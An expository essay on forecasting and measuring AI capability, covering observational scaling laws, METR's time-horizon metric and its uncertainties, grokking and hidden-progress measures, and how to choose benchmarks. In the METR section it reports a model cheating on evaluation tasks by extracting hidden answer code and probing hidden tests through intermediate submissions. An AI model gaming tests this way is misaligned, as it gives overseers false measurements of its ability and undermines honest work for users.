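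The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and that the rate was otherwise unchanged. METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. It also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check.

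### Forecasting one test from others

A common scale has more predictive value if it also forecasts results on tests that did not go into it. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, tried this with about 100 public models, without training any of their own. They based their forecasts on the large overlap between benchmarks, which earlier researchers had noticed. One of those researchers had found that a single factor explained 85 percent of the variation in scores on two leaderboards.

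They applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. This method finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation between models. The first component, roughly an average of all the scores, captured nearly 80 percent of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97 percent. The second component gave extra weight to mathematics and code, and the third mostly to programming.

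The method has two equations. The first says how a model family turns training compute into ability:

ability = θ × log(compute) + ν

The constants θ and ν differ between families. The second equation turns ability into the error rate on a new task, using constants that are the same for all families:

error rate = h × logistic(β × ability + α)

Here ability can have several components, each with its own weight in β, and h sets the highest possible error rate. A model family can therefore be inefficient at gaining ability, but two models with the same ability should get the same score on the new task, whichever family they come from. Forecasts based on pretraining loss lack this advantage because the relation between loss and accuracy changes with the training data.

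For example, ten times the compute raised the first component by 0.52 in the Llama-2 family but by only 0.17 in the Pythia family. On these fitted lines, a Llama-2 model trained with 10^23 FLOPs has a value of 0.12. A Pythia model would need about 15 times as much compute to match it, if the Pythia line continued that far. Ruan and colleagues use such comparisons to state any model's ability as the compute a Llama-2 model would have needed to match it, even for GPT-4, whose training compute is secret. The lines fit closely, but a close fit is weaker evidence for a family with only three sizes, such as Llama-2.

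Ruan and colleagues report that several emergent abilities followed a smooth S-curve on this scale, and that they could predict the rise using only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. The original curves looked so abrupt partly because each model family has only a few sizes, and using many families fills the gaps between them. The researchers also report that they used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to precisely forecast GPT-4's performance as an agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks in several steps.

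The agent forecast predicted GPT-4's performance on an agent test from its scores on ordinary benchmarks, which were available only after GPT-4 had been trained. Such forecasts are useful because agent tests are expensive. To forecast the performance of a model that doesn't exist yet, a developer also has to know how ability depends on compute in that model's family.

The 97 percent figure is probably also high in large part because the models range widely in ability. Nearly every score rises with model size, so scores on almost any eight benchmarks will correlate across a group that includes both weak and strong models. Ten frontier models of similar strength could differ in ways that the three components don't capture.

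Researchers have since used the ECI to track ability over time instead of over compute. *Item Response Scaling Laws* combines the formula for items with the formula for scale. METR relates ability to the time people need for a task.

### METR's time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50 percent time horizon, which is the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, as for 29 percent of the tasks in the version that Nguyen and Fithian examined, it uses an expert's estimate. A model then attempts each task several times, and software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits this curve to the results:

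P(success) = logistic(β × (ln h − ln t))

This is the formula for latent ability with the logarithm of the task's length, t, in place of difficulty. The slope β and the 50 percent horizon h are estimated separately for each model. The 80 percent horizon comes from the same curve:

80 percent horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 70 minutes in March 2026, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.6. The curve then gives these success rates:

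| Length of task for a person | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 1 hour | 81% |
| 8 hours | 56% |
| 40 hours | 33% |

The last figure is an extrapolation, because METR's suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours.

The horizon measures task difficulty, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works alone for 12 hours. Models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human times are those of someone like a new employee, who doesn't already know the project.

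A model's chance of success also varies among tasks near its horizon, rather than being about 50% on each. GPT-5's horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take humans 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time is therefore a useful guide to difficulty on average but a poor one for a single task.

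Because human working time is a unit from outside the tests, METR can add longer tasks to the scale by timing people on them, without waiting for models whose results link the old and new tasks. This works only if an hour of human work is about equally hard for a model on the old tasks and the new ones.

### How fast the horizon doubles

The original data covered 2019 to early 2025, and the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. In the new estimates, the doubling time depended on both the period and the suite used.

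| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, enlarged suite | Growth per year, enlarged suite | Forecast for September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times | 14 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times | 23 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times | 47 hours |

METR used the old values for pre-2023 models, so the two figures in the first row share part of their data. The forecasts start from the 320 minutes of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and run for 280 days, until about the release of GPT-6 Astra. All three forecasts use the same kind of curve, but the highest is more than three times the lowest.

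The doubling times differ between the two suites mostly because the enlarged suite gave lower horizon estimates for old models and higher ones for new models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent, although the models themselves had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks had a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for choosing them.

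Forecasters have already tested the trend on later models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, describes the forecast she published on 14 January. The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She forecast 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and put her 80th percentile at about 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

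METR's next suite had much longer tasks, including some that call for judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months. If the working-week figure refers to the 50 percent horizon, it was close to the forecast from the fastest trend, while the forecast from the longest record, which might have seemed the safest basis, was only about a third of the true value. The exponential shape held up well. However, because the tasks changed, this is a less strict test of the forecasts than it looks.

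### Readings that depend on the analysis

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting software, which had included a penalty that pulled β towards zero. The penalty made the curves too shallow, which overstated the 50 percent horizons of the strongest models and understated those of the weakest. The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, or about 40 days of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

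A later analysis that month by METR (2026) found other choices that matter more.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 either way |
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 |
| Errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |

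Because of the curve's shape, failing easy tasks can even lengthen a model's measured time horizon. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. When METR changed all those failures into successes, the model's 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A logistic curve has to be shallow to allow for failures on very easy tasks, and a shallow curve takes longer to fall to 50 percent. Results from many long tasks would limit this effect, but the suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had human times for just five of them.

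A few tasks can also make a large difference. Most of the effect of leaving out the public tasks came from a small group of AI research problems. Opus 4.5 solved four of these in 0 to 50 percent of its attempts, and Opus 4.6 solved them in 86 to 100 percent. The developer, Anthropic, told METR that it had not trained on these problems, and METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply very good at this type of task.

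GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) tested in June, cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
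| Leave out the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of about 4.6 doublings. Even at one doubling every 89 days, this would be more than a year of progress. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for a user who needs honest work. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it properly, so the rule can underestimate its ability. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

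METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other models. This is a sensible use of the trend, but it means Sol's horizon can't also be evidence for the trend.

By then the suite had the same ceiling problem as FrontierMath. A scale with no upper limit still needs tasks that the best models often fail, and in a report on its work up to February, METR (2026) called even the enlarged suite nearly saturated. From May, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

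### Does a constant failure rate explain the curve?

The time horizon would be more fertile if some law explained how success falls with length. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed one in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose a model has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

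P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

If a model has an independent 50 percent chance of getting through each hour of a task, it completes 50 percent of one-hour tasks, 25 percent of two-hour tasks and about 6 percent of four-hour tasks. The chance of an exact match on a long answer is likewise the product of the independent chances of getting each part right.

The law has only one constant, so it makes a forecast that the logistic curve doesn't. A success rate of 80 percent requires

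t = h × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32 × h

The 80 percent horizon should therefore be 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon for every model. The next table compares this prediction with METR's values. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, collects the values for o3 and GPT-5. METR tested o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 on the original suite.

| Model | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon by Ord's law | 80 percent horizon by METR's fit | Ratio in METR's fit |
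|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 min | 30 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 93 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (enlarged suite) | 719 min | 231 min | about 70 min | 0.10 |

The law is too optimistic in all four cases, by a factor of more than three for Opus 4.5. For a 93-minute task, the law predicts that Opus 4.5 will succeed 80 percent of the time, but the rate on METR's curve is about 66 percent.

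The interval for Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon was very wide, from 110 to 1,268 minutes. Even the lower end would imply an 80 percent horizon of 35 minutes, which is still above 27. But the 27-minute figure is also uncertain, because it comes from the fitted curve rather than a direct count of tasks on which the model succeeded 80 percent of the time. METR's analysis also suggests that its method tends to underestimate 80 percent horizons.

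When METR used other curves for recent models, the largest changes were a 35 percent cut in the 50 percent horizon and a doubling of the 80 percent horizon. If both applied fully to Opus 4.5, the law would forecast an 80 percent horizon of 60 minutes, and the measurement would be 54. Nobody has shown that they do, and METR made these comparisons on the enlarged suite. Still, the altered data for Opus 4.6 also suggest a smaller gap between forecast and measurement. Without its failures on very short tasks, Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent horizon of 9 hours. The law then forecasts an 80 percent horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, and the measured one was just over 2 hours.

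Those short-task failures are also a problem for the law itself. A model with a half-life of 12 hours should fail a one-minute task about once in a thousand attempts. But real models sometimes misread an instruction or a file format, and the risk of such a mistake doesn't grow with the length of the task.

The law could also hold for each task but not for the suite as a whole. Suppose a model has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its success rate over all the tasks falls to 80 percent at about 40 minutes and to 50 percent at about 3 hours, a ratio of 0.22. The hard tasks cause early failures, while the easy ones keep the average up at longer lengths. GPT-5 always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at others of similar length, which suggests that real suites vary this way.

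Another possibility is that the failure rate really does change with length. The Weibull curve, which METR also tried, allows for this:

P(success) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale, and k = 1 gives Ord's law. Opus 4.5's two horizons would require a k of about 0.48. When k is below 1, the risk per minute falls as tasks get longer. This might happen if agents that get through the early steps can usually correct later mistakes. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern, so we can't tell from the curve alone which explanation is right.

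METR compared the curves by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. The Weibull curve did about as well as the usual logistic curve, and a logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best. A shared slope makes the ratio between the two horizons constant, as Ord's law does, but the ratio is about 0.19 in METR's figures for Opus 4.6, compared with 0.32 under Ord's law. The apparent drop in the ratio from o3 to Opus 4.5 may therefore be mostly noise from fitting each model's slope separately. Ord could be right that a simple rule connects the two horizons, even though a constant failure rate gives the wrong ratio.

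### Findings about AI or products of the method?

Nguyen and Fithian give the best evidence that the choice of scale affects the trend. To fit its curve, METR assumes that difficulty for a model rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced that line with a flexible curve, fitted to 228 tasks and 26 models. Their fuller version also gives each task its own hidden difficulty, which can differ from what its length would suggest. Their curves predicted held-out results better than METR's.

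Difficulty barely changed with task length between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily outside that range. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Equal steps on METR's graph do not represent equal gains in ability at software tasks, which supports Lewis's (2026) argument that AI capability has no good y-axis.

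Part of the faster growth since 2024 could come from this flat stretch, because models such as GPT-4o entered it with horizons of about 5 minutes and later models quickly moved past it. But the flat stretch can't explain all of the faster growth, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it at 60 minutes, and Opus 4.5, released nine months later, reached 320 minutes. That is a doubling about every 113 days, still much faster than the long-run rate of every 196 days.

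Critics have also complained that there are too few tasks. One of METR's researchers, replying to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, wrote that they had made about as few as they could while keeping the error bars acceptable. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the newer model was plainly better. This objection goes a little too far, because the difference between the two models is more certain than their separate intervals suggest. Both took many of the same tasks, so an unusually easy set would raise both horizons together.

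Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They argue that METR's method does not create the trend, because the software estimates each model's horizon without using release dates and so cannot arrange the horizons along an exponential curve.

The growth is also very large compared with the known errors. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to 12 hours, doubling every 4.6 months. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 were half as long, the doubling time would be 5.2 months, and if it were twice as long, 4.0 months. An error of this size can make a comparison between two new models unreliable, but it has little effect on a trend over three years. The choice of starting year and tasks affects the doubling time more than such an error does.

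Agreement between scales is further evidence, though weaker than it looks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* mentions a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. The ECI rises 14 or 15 points a year, so the horizon should double about every four months, as it has. But people found the rule by comparing the same models on both scales, so the two rates would have to roughly match for those models anyway.

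A better test uses one scale to forecast the other for new models. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. METR's November figure of about a working week is close to this, if both refer to the same success rate. A single match is weak evidence, but more matches like it could show that the scales measure something common to many tests.

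Naam accepts that the trends may be correct for the benchmarks but objects to applying them to real work. Both scales rely mostly on tasks with clear answers that software can check. METR has found similar exponential growth in several other fields, but with horizons of very different lengths, so neither the growth nor the number of hours applies to AI in general. In its November suite, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

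## Measures of progress that test scores do not show

The forecasts discussed so far all use a model's answers or the probabilities it gives to text. Researchers can also measure a model's parameters and the numbers it calculates while producing an answer. These measurements are no use to a buyer, so they belong with pretraining loss in the earlier two-by-two table. They could still be valuable for forecasting, because some of them change steadily while every test score is flat.

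### Learning long after memorising

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) describes an extreme case of hidden progress. Small networks trained on a fixed set of examples of artificial problems learned those examples perfectly but did no better than chance on new ones. After much more training, their scores on the new examples became perfect too. The researchers called this delayed improvement grokking and found that it took more training when there were fewer examples.

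Grokking depends on how researchers train the network. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the artificial problems where it normally occurs. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that in typical large-scale training, test results follow training results closely, so grokking may be a poor model of how large systems learn. Grokking appeals to researchers mainly because the networks involved are small enough to analyze in detail.

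### The algorithm inside the network

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a network trained to add two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For 100 and 50, the answer is 37. They trained the network, a one-layer transformer, on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low for about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) and then rose to nearly 100 percent.

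From the finished network's parameters, Nanda and colleagues worked out that it adds by turning around a circle, much as people add hours on a clock. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The network then

1. converts the inputs a and b into the sines and cosines of wa and wb;
2. combines them with the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a similar one for the sine;
3. gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c));
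4. adds up the scores for several values of k and picks the answer with the highest total.

The right answer scores 1 for every k, because the angle is then a whole number of turns. A single value of k isn't enough to separate the right answer clearly from wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer that is too low by 8 scores 0.998. This network used five values, which the researchers called key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer totals 5 and the one too low by 8 totals only about 1.4.

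To check this, the researchers wrote the network's outputs as a sum of waves and removed some of them. Removing any one of the five key frequencies made the loss much worse, while removing all the other waves lowered the loss by 70 percent. This is much better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the network needs the key frequencies and doesn't need the rest.

### Restricted and excluded loss

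Nanda and colleagues then applied the same idea to earlier versions of the network, using two measures. The restricted loss is the network's loss when its output keeps only a constant and the waves at the five key frequencies, so it measures how well the trigonometric algorithm works by itself. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the researchers remove only the key frequencies, so it measures how well the network does without the algorithm. Early in training, that performance comes from memorization.

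| Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | stays high | falls | stays high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | starts to fall | rises | stays high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

The network first memorises the training pairs. It then builds the algorithm alongside the memorised answers and relies more and more on the algorithm. Test accuracy jumps only in the last phase, when the network loses the memorised answers. The researchers attribute this to weight decay, which favours the algorithm because it works with smaller parameters. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never learned to add new pairs. The jump appears in test loss as well as accuracy, so all-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain it.

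Both measures start to change about 8,000 epochs before the test loss drops, but nobody could have used them as a warning because the researchers found the five key frequencies by studying the finished network. At epoch 5,000, someone would have had to pick five frequencies out of 56, which can be done in almost four million ways. Nanda and colleagues also tracked how strongly the parameters were concentrated on a few frequencies. This measure doesn't require knowing the key frequencies, but it rose sharply only in the last phase, when the test loss dropped.

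They acknowledge that their measures apply only to small networks on this one task, and that they can't predict when a jump will come. Predicting the delay from the task and the network's design is still an open question, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026).

The explanation behind a measure can also be incomplete. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes one team's explanation of how networks learn group operations, a family of tasks that includes this kind of addition. A second team argued that this explanation was incomplete, and a third found gaps in both. A progress measure based on the first explanation could have missed part of what the networks were learning.

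### Hidden progress on parities

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied a task where a score can't show partial progress. The network receives a string of random bits and has to output whether the number of 1s among three particular bits is odd or even, without being given which three. If the string has 50 bits, there are 19,600 possibilities. A network that uses two of the correct bits and a wrong third one is right half the time, the same as guessing. For most network designs, the error stayed near 50 percent for a long time and then fell rapidly.

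The evidence is against this being a blind search that eventually gets lucky, although it looks like one. A blind search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, which never happened in a million runs. Runs with the same initial parameters also took similar amounts of time, even when they saw different random examples.

Barak and colleagues found that training changes the parameters for the relevant bits slightly more than the others from the start. The differences are too small to affect the answers at first, but they accumulate. The researchers proved that, in a simplified network, the error stays at or above 49 percent for almost all the time before success, and that this share of the time approaches 100 percent as the number of bits grows.

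Their progress measure is the largest change in any parameter since training began. It grows gradually during the flat period, and it looks different when the network trains on random labels that it can't learn. Calculating it doesn't require knowing the relevant bits, which is an advantage over restricted loss. However, the researchers chose it because of their theory of this task. They also only plotted its growth and did not forecast when a given run would succeed.

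### How small jumps add up to a smooth curve

The same kind of task can help explain why pretraining loss falls so smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest that a model's knowledge consists of separate facts and skills, which they call quanta. A model has either learned a quantum or not, and it learns the most frequently used ones first. Suppose the share of text that requires the k-th quantum is

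p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1))

If each quantum reduces the loss by the same amount on the text that requires it, the loss after learning n of them is

L(n) ≈ E + B · n^(−α)

where B is a constant. If every quantum also takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model's size, and the loss follows a scaling law with exponent α. The exponent would then describe how quickly skills become rarer, which is the sort of explanation that fitted scaling laws lack.

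Michaud and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of 500 parity tasks, some much more common than others. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped abruptly, but the drops came at different scales, and the average loss over all the tasks fell smoothly along a power law.

If language models work this way, a smooth loss curve is poor evidence that abilities grow smoothly. The researchers measured a scaling exponent of 0.083 for the Pythia models. According to the theory, doubling a model's size would then double the number of quanta it has learned but lower the reducible part of the loss by only about 6 percent. A forecaster could predict that reduction exactly and still not know which skills the larger model would gain.

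In principle, the theory could also help predict when a model will learn a skill from how often text requires it. It implies that a skill used a tenth as often needs ten times as much training data. Michaud and colleagues tried to automatically identify these skills, which they call quanta, in a language model, and tentatively found that their frequencies roughly follow the expected power law. But they did not forecast when any particular ability would appear.

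The evidence from real text is mixed. The loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting tokens in this second group takes several quanta. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since the theory can then explain both sudden and gradual improvement. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory predicts the exponent for model size accurately but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

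### Attempts on language models

Researchers have since looked for hidden progress in language models. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) reports a delay like the one in grokking. Models with 35 to 130 million parameters first did well on grammar questions whose key phrase appeared verbatim in their training text, and later on other questions about the same rule.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model that sends each piece of text through a few of its many "experts", or subnetworks. They used edit distance to compare the sequences of experts that different texts pass through. These sequences became more alike after the loss on the texts had levelled off, and the change correlated strongly with benchmark scores. However, the study covered only ten versions of the model, and two quantities that both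 change steadily over ten points will usually correlate. Li and colleagues also selected the texts partly by their final training loss, so a developer would need another way to choose texts during training.

*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) reports the closest thing to an early warning of a change in a benchmark score. The paper uses RankMe, which measures how many independent directions a model's internal activations occupy. If they spread evenly over eight directions, for example, RankMe is 8. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, RankMe fell and recovered about 49,000 training steps before the model improved at logical deduction puzzles.

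The early fall in RankMe would be little use as a warning. RankMe reached its minimum at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000, while accuracy on the puzzles was still zero at step 10,000. A similar early fall occurred on every other benchmark Billa tested. It also occurred on the same puzzles in a 410-million-parameter model, whose accuracy peaked at 28 percent and then fell to 4 percent. Billa found the puzzles by screening seven additional benchmarks for one that the larger model learned late.

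Tracking whether a model has learned the parts of a particular skill may be more promising. According to *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), abilities appeared suddenly in small Pythia models when they learned the relevant attention patterns, meaning which earlier tokens they use to predict the next one. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) predicts how models will learn new combinations of skills without testing them on those combinations. It bases its predictions on how closely the models' internal representations of the combinations resemble those of other tasks.

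Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, forecast the emergence of induction in individual training runs and counted the false alarms. Induction is the skill of copying a pattern from earlier in the text. For example, if "Maria Lopez" appeared earlier, a model with this skill predicts "Lopez" after the next "Maria". Researchers already knew that a simpler mechanism, which attends to the previous token, forms before induction.

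Howe trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in their random seeds. The simpler mechanism appeared a median of 975 steps before induction, or about 15 percent of the time that induction took to develop. Its timing predicted almost perfectly the order in which the runs developed induction (a rank correlation of 0.977). A rule based on the training loss predicted the order equally well, but it triggered only 50 steps before induction, so it was mostly detecting the jump as it happened. The correlation alone does not show this difference in lead time.

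Howe then set the forecasting rule before testing it on new runs. Induction appeared within the forecast 300-step window in all ten runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs on a new artificial language. The rule failed when Howe halved the learning rate, which made the gap 2.3 times as long. Howe replaced it with a forecast that induction would appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step at which the mechanism formed, and this was right in all five new runs.

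The first signal can also give false alarms. Howe made a language in which attending to the previous token is useful by itself, then trained ten models that couldn't learn induction. Attention to the previous token still formed in all ten, so each gave a false alarm. Requiring a slight improvement in copying at the same time removed the false alarms.

These forecasts are good, but they predict a narrow skill in tiny models, not a benchmark score. Howe was the only author and registered the predictions in his own public code repository. The signal also had limited room to improve on a simple guess, because induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400 in all 30 runs. According to Howe, *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) already predicts the typical time from the training settings and text statistics. A signal from inside the run would help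 more where runs differ widely, as in those where Zhao and colleagues found that the random seed determined success or failure.

Howe doesn't claim the method is ready for frontier models. Most abilities that worry developers have no known precursor, and a developer usually trains a frontier model only once, so there are no failed runs for measuring false alarms. A developer could create failed runs by omitting the training data an ability requires, but would first have to know which data to omit.

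## Choosing a metric for a given purpose

Most people who need a benchmark score have to choose among metrics they can calculate from a model's outputs, because they can't look inside the model or train thirty copies of it. The best choice depends on the decision the score is for.

Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* distinguishes two uses of a benchmark. A team improving a model can use it as a compass to tell whether a change helped, and it doesn't matter much if every score is a few points too high. Someone deciding whether a system is ready for release needs a certificate, so the score itself must be accurate. A developer who misreads a compass wastes a training run, but a bad certificate usually harms people who had no part in the test.

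Both of these uses concern models that already exist. Planning a training run and watching for a dangerous ability also require forecasts, so they need a metric with predictive value.

### Choosing a model to deploy

A firm choosing a model should give most weight to descriptive usefulness. If nobody will check the output, the metric should be the share of the firm's own tasks that the model completes in full, which the firm can convert into a cost. Suppose model A completes 60 percent of tasks and costs $2 per task, while model B completes 70 percent and costs $5. If each failure costs $20 to fix, A costs $10 per task on average (2 + 0.4 × 20) and B costs $11. If each failure costs $50, A costs $22 and B costs $20. B becomes the cheaper choice once a failure costs more than $30, a threshold the firm cannot find on a leaderboard.

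The firm should also test each model with the amount of computation it is willing to pay for. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, which is ten to a thousand times the usual budget. Scores on several benchmarks, including FrontierMath, kept rising well past the usual level, so a buyer who will use 100,000 tokens on a task learns little from a score obtained with 10 million.

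In one version of the experiment, the software told the model whether each answer was correct and let it submit up to 999 answers, stopping at the first correct one. A firm with an automatic test for its work, such as a software company, could similarly let a model retry until its work passes. A law firm has no such test for a contract, so the version without feedback is a better guide to the results it will get.

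Even a firm's own test can leave out things that matter to its decision. Koyejo cites interviews in which people working on products and policy often found benchmarks inadequate for important decisions, including those built for their specific task. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives some likely reasons. Real tasks are connected to other tasks and other people, their goals may change, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. A firm can partly compensate by running a trial before it commits.

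By choosing a metric this specific, the firm gives up most of its value for forecasting next year's model.

### Ranking models

A metric used to rank models can meet a lower standard than one used to decide on a purchase, because only the order of the models has to be right. But that order should also hold on tests that nobody has run, or it only ranks the models on one set of questions. Fertility therefore matters for ranking too, in the limited sense that one ranking should predict others.

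*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes an "iron rule" in machine learning that researchers justify a new method largely by beating the best existing score on a benchmark. The phrase comes from Moritz Hardt, whose book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) examines when such comparisons can be trusted. He summarises his view in an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

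Hardt's main claim is that rankings carry over from one dataset to another much better than scores do. The order of popular models on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, largely matches their order on the much bigger ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot from noisy web data, making it as different from ImageNet as possible except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Koyejo describes a similar result from 2019. When researchers collected new test images for ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed.

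Statisticians advise keeping test data locked away, because people who see the results repeatedly will start fitting their models to the test, but machine learning researchers put theirs online. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), this is why Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning".

Hardt doesn't think the old stability of model rankings extends to language models. One reason is that developers train them on huge collections of web text, and some models get far more material resembling the test than others, so a weaker model may rank higher. He proposes training every model on the same practice material before testing it.

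Training the models further before testing them should give a fairer comparison of their underlying ability, but it also changes what the score describes. A buyer who will use a model as it comes wants to know how well it does without that training. Outsiders also often can't train closed models further.

The second reason is that modern leaderboards combine many tasks, and no perfect rule exists for combining several rankings into one. Suppose a leaderboard orders models by their average rank on three tests. Model P beats model Q on the first two, and Q beats P on the third. With no other models, P has an average rank of 1.33 and Q has 1.67, so P is first. Then two weaker models join that lose to both P and Q on the first two tests but beat P on the third.

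| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |

Q is now first, although neither P nor Q has changed. Averaging scores instead of ranks would avoid this problem, but then tests with widely varying scores would have more influence than tests with similar scores. According to Hardt, a benchmark with more varied tasks is necessarily more sensitive to irrelevant changes.

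Human graders also have fewer and fewer ways to judge the best models, and using another model as the judge helps only a little. Model judges favour their own outputs. Researchers can correct for such biases with a small number of human judgments, but Hardt reports that when the tested model is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgments would.

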